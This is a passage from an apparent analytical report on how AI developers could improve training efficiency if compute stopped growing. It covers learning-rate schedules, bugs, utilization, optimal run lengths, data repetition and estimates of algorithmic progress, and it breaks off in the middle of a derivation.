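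The paper's headline result is a 60% saving in compute. A model with 610 million parameters, trained on 80 tokens per parameter with the learning rate decayed to zero, beat the same model trained on 200 tokens per parameter with the usual schedule, a gain of at least a factor of 2.5. This is much more than the 14% at 20 tokens per parameter, but there are two reasons to read it cautiously.

The 2.5 figure comes from a comparison that holds the model's size fixed. At 80 tokens per parameter, a small model already has more text than it can use efficiently, so lowering its loss by adding more takes a lot of extra compute. By the corrected formula, a developer could have matched the loss of the 200-token run by training a larger model, with 1.6 billion parameters, using about 1.65 times the compute of the 80-token run. The 2.5 figure is right for a developer who needs a small model because it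 is cheap to serve, while 1.65 is closer for one who only wants the best model.

The comparison also used a peak learning rate the team had chosen on a small model trained with the usual schedule. The best peak for that schedule falls as runs get longer, while the best peak for decay to zero hardly changes. In a model with 111 million parameters at 200 tokens per parameter, decay to zero was 2.8% better at the shared peak but only 1.6% better when each schedule had its own best peak. So part of the 60% probably comes from a badly chosen peak. Bergsma and colleagues also suggest that decay to zero could have saved most of the compute used to train Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter model, but they extrapolate this from much smaller models.

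A wrong peak learning rate can waste a lot of compute even when the schedule stays the same. Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in the GPT-3 recipe, which many optimizer studies had used as their baseline, and a model with 100 million parameters trained up to twice as fast. Researchers had been reporting that new optimizers were about twice as fast as this weak baseline. When Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer separately, in models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

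A bug can make the wrong setting look best. The inventors of the optimizer Sophia claimed that it trained models twice as fast as AdamW, whose learning rate they had carefully tuned. But their code did not fully shuffle the training data, and with badly shuffled data AdamW works best at a much lower learning rate. With proper shuffling, Wen and colleagues found no significant advantage for Sophia in models below half a billion parameters. Bergsma's team had a similar problem when it first tried decaying the learning rate to zero in a popular small codebase. The old schedule gave better results, and raising the learning rate made training diverge. After the team switched from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers, the higher rate worked and decay to zero did better than the old schedule. A developer that measured the precision fix at the old learning rate would have missed most of its value.

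### When extra compute cannot make up for the error

In reinforcement learning, performance is usually a pass rate, the share of problems the model solves, and it levels off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how. They describe each training recipe with a curve

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

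where R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A the ceiling the run approaches, C_mid the compute at which it has made half of its total gain, and B the steepness of the rise.

One of the changes they tested fixes the mismatch between the program that generates attempts and the program that learns from them. Developers at MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, had traced much of the mismatch to the model's final layer, which produces the probabilities for the next token. Calculating that layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 for an 8-billion-parameter model learning to solve math problems.

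A single compute-equivalent gain cannot describe such a fix. Suppose both recipes start at 0.25, with C_mid and B both equal to 1. The ceilings come from the experiment, and the other values were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Compute with the fix | Pass rate | Compute needed without the fix | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.52 | no finite amount | undefined |

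The gain from a fix depends on how long the developer trains. In a short run, the fix would look equivalent to doubling compute, but in a longer run the faulty recipe could never catch up. Such fixes matter most to a developer that plans to respond to a chip shortage with longer runs, because a faulty recipe would largely stop improving the model and much of the extra training time would be wasted.

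The two ceilings are extrapolations. At this stage of the study, Khatri and colleagues first ran most experiments for about 4,000 GPU-hours and extended only the stable ones. But their method passed one demanding test. When they trained the final recipe for 100,000 GPU-hours, the run closely followed a curve they had fitted to its first half. They also found that many popular adjustments, such as how to average the loss or how to order the problems, mostly affect how fast a run approaches its ceiling and hardly change the ceiling. The benefit of these adjustments can fairly be described as a gain in compute.

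### Idle chips

The compute lost to idle hardware is easier to bound, because utilization cannot exceed 100%. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes how ByteDance trained a model with 175 billion parameters on 12,288 GPUs at 55.2% of their peak speed. That was 1.34 times the speed of Megatron-LM, a widely used open training system, which implies that Megatron-LM reached about 41%. Chips lose time when they wait for data from other chips, for the next batch of text or for an earlier part of the model to finish. ByteDance got much of its improvement by sending data while the chips were still calculating.

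Reported figures for other large runs are similar. Megatron-LM reached 30% on a single chip in 2019, Google's PaLM 46% in 2022, Llama 3.1 between 38% and 43% in 2024, and Llama 4 about 39% in 2025. Perfect use of every chip would therefore speed up training by a factor of 1.8 over ByteDance's 55% and 3.3 over Megatron-LM's 30%. No developer will achieve perfect use, since chips in a large cluster have to exchange data. Going from Llama 4's 39% to ByteDance's 55% would speed up training by a factor of 1.4.

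Utilization showed no clear upward trend in those years, in part because much of the engineers' work went into keeping it from falling. Clusters grew from one chip to tens of thousands, and communication between chips takes more time in a larger cluster. If the stock of chips were fixed, the same effort might raise utilization further, though the remaining gain would still be small. Utilization also leaves out some of the time a run loses to breakdowns. In one production run lasting several weeks, ByteDance's system repaired and restarted training more than 100 times.

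### Could a bug make training a hundred times worse?

Goedecke writes about "silly bugs that make training a hundred times worse", a much larger factor than any measured above. He gives no measurement, and "a hundred times worse" could mean several things.

The formula predicts that Chinchilla will finish with a loss of about 1.97. If a bug wasted 99% of the pretraining compute, the best a developer could do with the rest is a model with about 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens, which would have a loss of about 2.17. Developers who predict the loss of a large run from smaller ones would be unlikely to miss a gap of 0.20. A bug that wastes half the compute raises the loss by only 0.02, or 1%, which they could easily mistake for an error in their prediction. The bugs that survive into finished models are therefore more likely to waste half the compute than 99% of it.

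Hugging Face's seed fault fits this pattern. It made a model with 3 billion parameters perform worse than one with 1.7 billion after the same number of training tokens. If the fault explains the whole difference, the larger model used at least 3/1.7, or about 1.8, times as much compute as it needed to reach that performance, and probably more, since the smaller model also had worse data. The engineers restarted the run early, so the finished model did not have the fault, and the mistake wasted about 9% of the planned compute.

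In reinforcement learning, a factor of a hundred is quite possible, but it can correspond to a small difference in test performance. In the example with the two ceilings, the faulty recipe would need a hundred times the compute to match the repaired run just before that run's pass rate reaches 0.52. With equal compute, the faulty recipe's pass rate would be 0.45. Goedecke could therefore be right about the factor even if the model that users receive is only seven percentage points worse on a test.

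Comparing a developer's models with those of other developers might expose a bug that all of its runs share, which predictions from its small runs cannot do. An online debate about algorithmic progress included one such comparison, between DeepMind's Gopher models from 2021 and two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, Gopher matches the other two with roughly a tenth of their compute. DeepMind was still following Kaplan's advice on model size, and nothing in its published method obviously explains the difference.

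The reply in that debate was that Gopher had better data. DeepMind's training set contained 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much as the other two families' training set, and 2.7 terabytes of news. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, though the researchers who ran it claim a factor of ten for their own newer dataset. If data accounts for a factor of three, tuning, unpublished methods and bugs would have to explain another factor of about three. The learning-rate schedule is an unlikely explanation, because all three families lowered the rate to about a tenth of its peak. Training on many books may also help on HellaSwag in particular, in which case the gap would be smaller on another test. The case shows that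 competent teams can differ by a large factor for reasons outsiders cannot identify, but it is weak evidence that bugs are among those reasons.

### Why measured gains are often too high

Most of these measurements come from models far smaller than the ones developers sell, and gains can change with model size. Wen and colleagues found that the best new optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Their fitted curves predict that Muon, a leading rival, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

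Qiu and colleagues dispute this. When they used a theoretically derived rule to adjust the learning rate and other settings to the model's width, the advantage stayed near 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they scaled the settings wrongly, it quickly disappeared. Wen's team extrapolated the settings for its largest models and checked the extrapolation with a full search only for AdamW. By the corrected formula, gains of 1.1 and 1.4 differ by about 0.013 in loss at that size and the 193 billion tokens of Wen's longest runs, and a slightly wrong learning rate for Muon could account for that. Qiu's explanation, that the settings were scaled wrongly, therefore seems at least as plausible as a real decline, but neither team tested models close to the size of commercial ones.

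Small tests can also make a good change look bad. At 2 tokens per parameter, Bergsma and colleagues found that decay to zero did worse than the usual schedule at every learning rate they tried. They suspect that short trial runs are one reason developers were slow to adopt decay to zero. Khatri and colleagues found that reinforcement-learning methods that lead at a small compute budget can fall behind at a large one.

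Gains from separate improvements also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured several improvements one at a time in a small transformer, including the optimizer, the placement of the layers that rescale the numbers, and the way the model represents word order. Multiplying these gains, together with the gain from replacing an older design with the transformer, gave a factor of 21.7, but the measured difference between the complete old and new systems was a factor of 7.9. For four changes made since the first transformers, the product was 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33, or 2.7 when they compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves. They attribute the gap to the way the parts of a modern system are suited to one another. An old part does more harm in a new system than it did among other old parts, so testing it there exaggerates the gain from replacing it. Multiplying the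 gains from repaired mistakes would probably overstate the total in the same way.

Finally, researchers mostly publish changes that worked. Wen and colleagues list the advertised speedups of ten new optimizers, which are 2x for eight of them, 3x for one, and 1.4x for Soap. Soap's inventors were among the few who had tuned the baseline independently, and their claim was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. This is stronger evidence of weak baselines than of unpublished failures, but both inflate published gains.

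Accounts of bugs are biased in a different way. Engineers write about the faults they found, especially those that ruined a run, and rarely devote an article to one that wasted 3% of the compute. Developers have also already fixed the most wasteful bugs on record, so the average compute those bugs wasted is a poor guide to how much the remaining bugs waste.

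## Working out how much longer training runs could become

A developer with a fixed number of chips can quadruple its training compute by extending a three-month run to a year. But a model that takes a year to train uses methods that are a year old when it is released, and a competitor that started later with better ones may already have overtaken it. Runs should therefore be shorter when methods are improving faster.

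### When to start a run

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this trade-off into a formula for Epoch AI. Suppose a developer needs a model by a fixed date T and starts training at an earlier date s. It uses the chips and methods available at the start, and these improve at a continuous rate g, so their quality at date s is proportional to e^(gs). The run produces

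yield = e^(gs) × (T − s)

Starting later increases the first factor and reduces the second. The derivative with respect to s is e^(gs) × [g(T − s) − 1], which is zero when the run lasts 1/g, so the best length doesn't depend on the deadline.

Suppose methods become three times as efficient each year, so that g is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10, and the model is due in two years. If one month of training with today's method counts as one unit, a developer that starts at once gets 24 units. A developer that starts with 11 months left gets 36 units, compared with 31 if it starts with six months left and 21 with three. The total changes slowly around the best run length, which is about 11 months, and a run half that long still produces 82% of the maximum.

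Sevilla and colleagues considered three things that might improve while a developer waits, which were the computing power a dollar buys, the size of its budget and the efficiency of its software. With the growth rates they had in 2022, the formula gave these lengths:

| What improves during the wait | g per year | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and software | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
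| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, budgets and software | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

The last two rows assume that a developer can't add chips once a run has begun. If it can, a growing budget is no reason to wait to start the run, because money that arrives later can still buy chips for it. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer adds new chips during the run but keeps the method it started with. The best length in that case is 10.2 months.

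Their least certain input was the rate of software progress, which was based on image-recognition models. In July 2025 Epoch AI replaced it with an estimate for language models of threefold a year, and assumed that computing power per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year. It left out budget growth, reasoning that developers can add chips midway through a run. Combined, these rates give a g of about 1.40 and a best length of 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

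### The best length in a plateau

During a compute plateau, chips don't improve and budgets don't grow, so g includes only software progress. If software progress is threefold a year, the best length for a training run is 1/ln 3 years, or about 11 months. The table also includes two slower rates, because estimates of software progress vary widely and the rate could fall once chips for experiments become scarce. These lengths come from applying the formula to plateau conditions and are not Epoch AI's own estimates. The last two columns compare models released on the same date and account for the older method that a longer run has to use.

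| Software progress per year | Best run length | Gain in effective compute over a 3-month run | Gain over a 7-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 11 months | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1.7-fold | 23 months | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 1.3-fold | 46 months | 6.0 | 2.8 |

The gains are much smaller than the increases in training time. An 11-month run has 3.6 times the compute of a three-month run, but its method is eight months older. If methods improve threefold a year, the older method roughly halves that advantage. Longer runs help most when methods are hardly improving, so an estimate that combines fast software progress with the sixfold gain in the bottom row would be inconsistent.

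The gain also depends on how long runs already are, and developers publish little about this. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an analysis of leaked data that found OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 leading language models released since 2020 and found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year. On that trend, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, though the confidence interval extends from August 2025 to September 2029. Reaching the limit in May 2027 at that growth rate would imply leading runs of about seven months in late 2026. This is an extrapolation, and actual runs could easily be half as long.

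If runs last seven months and software improves threefold a year, developers already have most of the gain from longer runs. Longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI's breakdown. If run length grew 1.4-fold a year, a seven-month run would become an 11-month one in only about 16 months, and longer runs would then stop contributing to growth.

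### Whether developers would train for that long

Ryan Greenblatt, writing in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), did not expect training runs to keep getting longer and thought they might get somewhat shorter. Methods had been improving quickly, especially in reinforcement learning, and a long run misses whatever researchers discover after it starts. He guessed that overall software progress was 4.5-fold a year, and at that rate the formula gives a best length of eight months in a plateau. He was writing about a world where compute was still growing, so his view is compatible with longer runs in a plateau if methods improve more slowly. He also noted that runs could get longer because each step of reinforcement learning may take more time as tasks get longer, but he didn't expect this to matter soon.

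Developers also seem never to have followed the formula. In a 2023 mentorship programme with Epoch AI, students tested it on 95 past training runs. The chips in those runs were on average two and a half years old, although the formula assumes that developers wait to buy the latest ones. Longer runs got more compute per dollar, so many developers could apparently have gained by training for longer. The students were more than 95% confident that the formula does not describe how developers chose run lengths. They still thought it plausible as an upper limit, since the longest run in their data lasted six months and exceeded only the strictest version of the formula.

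Much of this criticism concerns new chips, which the formula would not need to include in a plateau. Developers would still have to predict software progress. Researchers connected with EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, told the students that they found such progress too unpredictable to plan around. A developer that expects methods to improve slowly might choose a two-year run and then regret it if someone publishes a better method in the third month.

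Epoch AI's researchers defended the formula as an upper limit but accepted that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and customers they lose by releasing late. The formula ignores this loss because it considers only the model's quality on its release date. A developer might instead train one model after another on the same chips, with users keeping each model until the next is ready. The run length that gives the highest average quality over that whole period, measured by the logarithm of effective compute, is 2/(3g), a third shorter than the formula's limit. That is about 7, 15 and 30 months for the three rates in the table. If progress is threefold a year, developers on Epoch AI's trend would already have reached the 7-month length.

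Upgrading a run midway, by contrast, makes longer runs worthwhile. Engineers can move a half-trained model to faster code or feed it better data, but they can't easily change its size or basic design. If improvements that can be applied midway arrive at rate a and those that can't arrive at rate f, the best length becomes ln(1 + a/f)/a. With threefold progress a year, split equally between the two, that is 15 months instead of 11. If engineers could apply every improvement to a run in progress, a developer would have no reason to delay starting one and could keep training the same model indefinitely.

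Some bug fixes do require restarting the run. Hugging Face had to restart SmolLM3 after 9% of its planned training because the fault was in the model's initial weights. In a 46-month run, a restart at the same point would lose about four months of training. Sevilla and colleagues also expected errors and broken hardware to make runs shorter than their formula implies. The 46-month figure is better read as a sign that methods would be improving too slowly to limit run length than as a realistic plan.

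### What four times the training buys

Extra training time can go into training the same model on more text or training a larger model. We can compare the two using the corrected Chinchilla formula. The original Chinchilla model is a convenient starting point because its compute was already well divided between model size and training text. The last column gives the increase in compute that would produce the same loss if the compute were well divided.

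| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 1 |
| Four times the tokens, same model | 70 billion | 5.6 trillion | 1.944 | 3.3 |
| Four times the compute, best split | 149 billion | 2.6 trillion | 1.940 | 4 |

Keeping the model the same size, rather than making it larger, wastes surprisingly little computation. The smaller model also takes less than half as much computation per word to run, which would matter a lot to a developer serving its users from a fixed stock of chips.

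Training longer helps much less when a model has already been trained on far more text than is efficient for its size. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, nearly a hundred times the Chinchilla ratio. By the same formula, training it on four times as many tokens would lower the loss by only about 0.013, the same reduction that 1.4 times the compute would give in a run that divided compute well between model size and data. A developer planning a longer run from the outset could avoid this by choosing a larger model, but extending the run of an existing small model would be a poor use of scarce chips.

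### Reading the same text again

The calculation above assumes that the extra tokens are new. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while compute for pretraining was growing fourfold a year. In a plateau, compute would no longer outgrow the supply of text. But a run four times as long might still need several times as much text at once, and a developer without that much would have to train on the same text more than once. Each complete pass through the data is called an epoch.

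The usual guidance on repeating data comes from a 2023 experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises the results: training for about four epochs does almost no harm, useful gains continue to about 16, and there are no gains after 40. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the effect more directly. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs, and trained others once on fresh text to find how many new tokens would have given the same loss.

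A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. In separate four-epoch runs with a billion unique tokens, each repeated token was worth on average 0.81 of a new one for a 59-million-parameter model and 0.59 for a billion-parameter model. The smaller model had about 17 unique tokens per parameter, close to Chinchilla's 20. If repeated tokens were also worth 0.81 of new ones for Chinchilla, four epochs of its text would be worth about 3.4 epochs of new text, and the longer run would be equivalent to 2.9 times the compute instead of 3.3.

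That may be too optimistic for a large model. Chai and Xiong also fitted a formula for the loss that repetition adds, compared with a run of the same length on new text. With loss in bits per byte of text, it is

added loss = 0.0203 × [(epochs − 1) × parameters / unique tokens]^1.07

For four epochs of Chinchilla's data, this comes to 0.0027 bits per byte, or roughly 0.007 in the table's units if a token is about four bytes long. The equivalent increase in compute is then only a factor of 2.4. The two estimates differ because the added loss depends only on the ratio of parameters to unique tokens, while new text lowers the loss of a large, well-trained model much less than that of a tiny one. The same added loss therefore cancels more of the large model's gain. Both figures are extrapolated from models at least 70 times smaller than Chinchilla, so 2.4 to 2.9 is a rough range.

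With a fixed amount of text, adding compute eventually stops lowering the loss. Chai and Xiong recommend raising model size and the number of epochs together until that happens. With a billion unique tokens, they predict that a model with 297 million parameters would reach the lowest loss after 5.6 epochs. That run takes about 40 times the compute of the best single-epoch run, far more than any of the increases in training time considered above. A developer that now trains on its best text only once could therefore lengthen its runs considerably before reaching this point, though one that already repeats its text several times has less room to do so.

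Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, recommend larger models and fewer epochs than Muennighoff's formula does. In their experiments, on models with up to a billion parameters, each additional epoch did more damage than the one before, because the models increasingly memorised their training text (overfitting). They tested their advice on 500 million unique tokens with 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs reached a perplexity of 17.7 (lower is better), while the 950-million-parameter model that Muennighoff's formula recommended, trained for seven epochs, reached 19.3. By Chai and Xiong's account, that much compute should already have been counterproductive for so little text, but their prediction rests on models with at most 361 million parameters, so the exact limit is unsettled.

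Part of the damage comes from setting weight decay too low. Weight decay pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, which discourages memorisation. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it from the standard 0.1 to 1.0 cut their measure of overfitting by about 70%. Kim and colleagues found that the best value for their larger models was more than 30 times the standard one. With 200 million training tokens and the standard setting, their model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million, but when they tuned weight decay for each size, performance kept improving as models got larger.

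Kim and colleagues then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. They estimate that with unlimited compute, the combined recipe would need 5.17 times less text than the ordinary one to reach the same loss. Running many models for every user would take a lot of compute, but they trained a single model with 300 million parameters to imitate eight others and kept 83% of the benefit. These results suggest that long runs would still be useful if text were scarce. The 5.17 doesn't translate directly into a gain in compute, because achieving that reduction in text takes a great deal of extra compute, which would be scarce during a plateau.

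Other changes give smaller improvements. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, randomly masked part of the training text and estimated that this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data. Chai and Xiong found that repeating each chunk of data several times in a row was much worse than spreading the repetitions out.

### When more pretraining makes a worse assistant

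Longer pretraining can lower a model's loss and still make the model worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was about 3% worse at following instructions and 2% worse on a set of science questions.

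Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any later change in its parameters. They trained small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more harm to the models trained for longer. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes this sensitivity to the falling learning rate in pretraining. As the learning rate falls, the model reaches parameters where small changes raise the loss more sharply. If so, lowering the learning rate to zero, which saved Bergsma and colleagues compute, could make a model harder to fine-tune. Developers would have to compare such schedules after fine-tuning as well as before.

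This harm is probably avoidable in most longer runs. It appeared in OLMo-1B at around 2,500 tokens per parameter, but Springer and colleagues did not see it in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. Rofin and colleagues found that models forgot less with a lower learning rate during instruction training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that more weight decay in pretraining improved later fine-tuning, so the higher weight decay that makes repeated text more useful may also reduce this harm. The risk is greatest for a developer that keeps its model small to save on running costs and spends all the extra training time on more text.

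### Longer reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning doesn't use up text in the same way, so a developer might prefer to spend the extra months on it. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that the returns are poor, based on charts OpenAI published for its reasoning models. On AIME, a mathematics competition, using 100 times as much compute to answer the questions raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for its reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much training compute.

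On the same slope, four times as much reinforcement learning would add about 10 percentage points on AIME. That is a respectable gain, but it used to add much less to total training time. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, reinforcement learning took only 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, according to *Predictable GRPO* (2026). At that ratio, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would have lengthened the whole training process by about a third. Once the two stages use equal compute, as xAI indicated for Grok 4 in 2025, a tenfold increase makes the whole process 5.5 times as long on the same chips. A three-month process would then take over 16 months, for a gain of about 16 points.

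In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain replies that the data are too limited to support such a precise conclusion. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, and Ord had to estimate the slopes from a handful of points. Better training methods can also make the curve steeper. In one published comparison, an improved recipe gave more than twice the slope of a common older one, though with much less compute than o1 or o3 used. Denain thinks OpenAI had little reason to economise at first, when reinforcement learning was a small part of the cost. Denain's reply is a good reason to doubt the factor of 10,000. But a better recipe is a software improvement, and an estimate that already counts software progress should not count it again as a benefit of longer training.

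It is also unclear whether returns fall gradually or stop. Khatri and colleagues fitted curves that level off at a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares that shape with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the observed training closely, because the ceiling usually becomes visible only beyond the compute most developers can afford. Predictions from either curve were reliable up to about twice the observed compute in mathematics, but were less accurate for coding and planning. A developer that quadrupled its reinforcement learning would exceed the range in which these predictions have worked, so it might not be able to predict the ceiling before reaching it.

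### Where the chip time would come from

Longer runs need more chip time for each model, and once compute stops growing, the developer has to take that time from other uses. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the share of three companies' R&D spending on compute that went to the final runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. If each company made its final runs four times as long, but kept the same number of chips on each run and released models as often as before, the runs would overlap and their share of the spending would quadruple.

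| Company | Share for final runs | Share if runs were four times as long | Fall in spending on everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | 9.6% | 38% | 32% |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 49% | 42% |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 90% | 88% |

OpenAI could have done this and kept two thirds of its other research compute, while MiniMax would have had almost nothing left. These estimates have wide margins of error and, as Denain and Wu point out, measure spending rather than operations. Chips spend more time idle during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

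A company could lengthen its training runs without cutting experiments by releasing fewer models. One year-long run uses the same chip time as four successive three-month runs, but users would wait longer for a new model. Using chips that now serve customers would avoid that delay, but customers would get slower answers or lower usage limits, and the company would lose revenue.

The low shares in the table also mean that a developer could increase training compute without lengthening the run, by moving chips from experiments to the final run. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 made up 9.6% of spending, so all of them would have fitted into about five weeks if they could have used every research chip at once. Communication between so many chips would slow the work down, however. If a developer can spare the chips, moving them is better than adding months because the run still finishes with a recent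 method. The formula for run length leaves out this option because it holds the number of chips fixed.

The software progress that limits how long a run should last comes from experiments. If a developer cuts experiments to free up chips for a larger run, its methods will probably improve more slowly. The formula would then favor a longer run next time, and the developer could keep moving chips out of research because the previous cut had made research seem less valuable.

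## Estimating how fast fixes keep coming when compute is flat

Researchers need chips to test new training methods, so a compute plateau would slow how fast methods improve as well as limit the size of training runs. The size of that slowdown depends on how fast methods improve today and how much of that speed comes from growing compute. Estimates of algorithmic progress include fixes and better data as well as new methods.

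### How fast methods improve today

Published estimates of this rate range from the equivalent of multiplying compute by about 3 every year to multiplying it by about 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 6. The paper combines scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate the effect of compute alone, since models in one family share a training method and differ mainly in compute. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 units of capability. The best models were gaining another 0.297 units a year that their compute did not explain. Matching that gain with compute alone would have required multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

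The result is very sensitive to the first of those numbers. Replacing 0.168 with the Llama 2 family's value of 0.20 gives a fourfold rate, while Llama 3.1's value of 0.12 gives a twentyfold rate. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no progress to fiftyfold.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) does a similar calculation with METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, and gets 3.5-fold. Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a 2025 guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei describes a steady stream of improvements, most worth about 1.2-fold, some twofold and a very few tenfold.

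Epoch AI lists most of the published estimates. The best guess in its newsletter is tenfold when reinforcement learning is included. The highest figures in the table come from a 2025 analysis by Scher, which measures something different from the other estimates.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Uncertainty range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2024 estimate | 3 | 1.5–64 | Pretraining |
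| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 | 2–37 | Length of tasks models can do |
| Amodei | about 4 | none given | Informal guess |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1–50 | Benchmark scores of the best models |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 2–50 | All training |
| Scher | 16–60 | 2–200 | Matching an existing model |

Even the lowest central estimate may be too high. The 2024 calculation assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is false. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could cut the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

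### Catching up is easier than moving ahead

Scher tracked the least compute anyone had needed to reach each of a series of capability levels. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and weighting the levels differently gave about 60-fold. These trends often rest on a handful of models, and at one capability level the fall was 30,000-fold a year. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. It is much more likely that the two companies' methods already differed when xAI trained Grok 4 than that methods improved fivefold in a month, a rate that would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

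A developer that is catching up can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of the larger model it wants to match. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train. But somebody had to train the larger model first. Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability but doesn't let a developer go beyond that level on the same compute.

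If compute stops growing, smaller developers could keep catching up for some time, but how much the best models improve depends on progress at the frontier. The estimates between threefold and tenfold come closer to measuring that progress than Scher's do. The calculations below start from threefold, the rate used in the run-length estimates above.

### A model in which compute drives research

Whitfill and colleagues describe research on training methods with an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

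dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of the method and E is the compute available for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help. If λ is 1, doubling the compute doubles the rate of improvement. If λ is lower, the rate less than doubles because some of the extra experiments duplicate others. β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 0 and E is fixed, efficiency rises by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, it rises by the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage. If β is above 1, even the absolute amount shrinks.

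Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ / A^β, so it rises with more experiments and falls as past gains accumulate. If E grows steadily, the two effects eventually balance, and efficiency then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments and compute for training grow together, so all progress ends up proportional to the growth of compute. If compute grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast. Applying this to OpenAI's own spending projections, they estimate that models that succeed at month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

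The main support for the model is that time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues also plotted time horizons against compute within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found roughly straight rising lines on logarithmic scales, with some levelling off at the top. They acknowledge that other models would predict the same pattern.

The biggest assumption is that experiments need chips and researchers' labour is never the limit, which rules out any speed-up from AI systems doing the research. An appendix instead gives labour about two thirds of the weight and compute one third. Halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff was growing only 1.6-fold a year, so labour had contributed little to the growth.

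### What the equation implies for a plateau

Whitfill and colleagues consider slower growth in compute but do not work out what happens when it stops. The solution follows from their equation. If E is constant, efficiency starts at 1 and g₀ is its growth rate when the plateau begins, the equation becomes dA/dt = g₀ × A^(1−β). Integrating it gives
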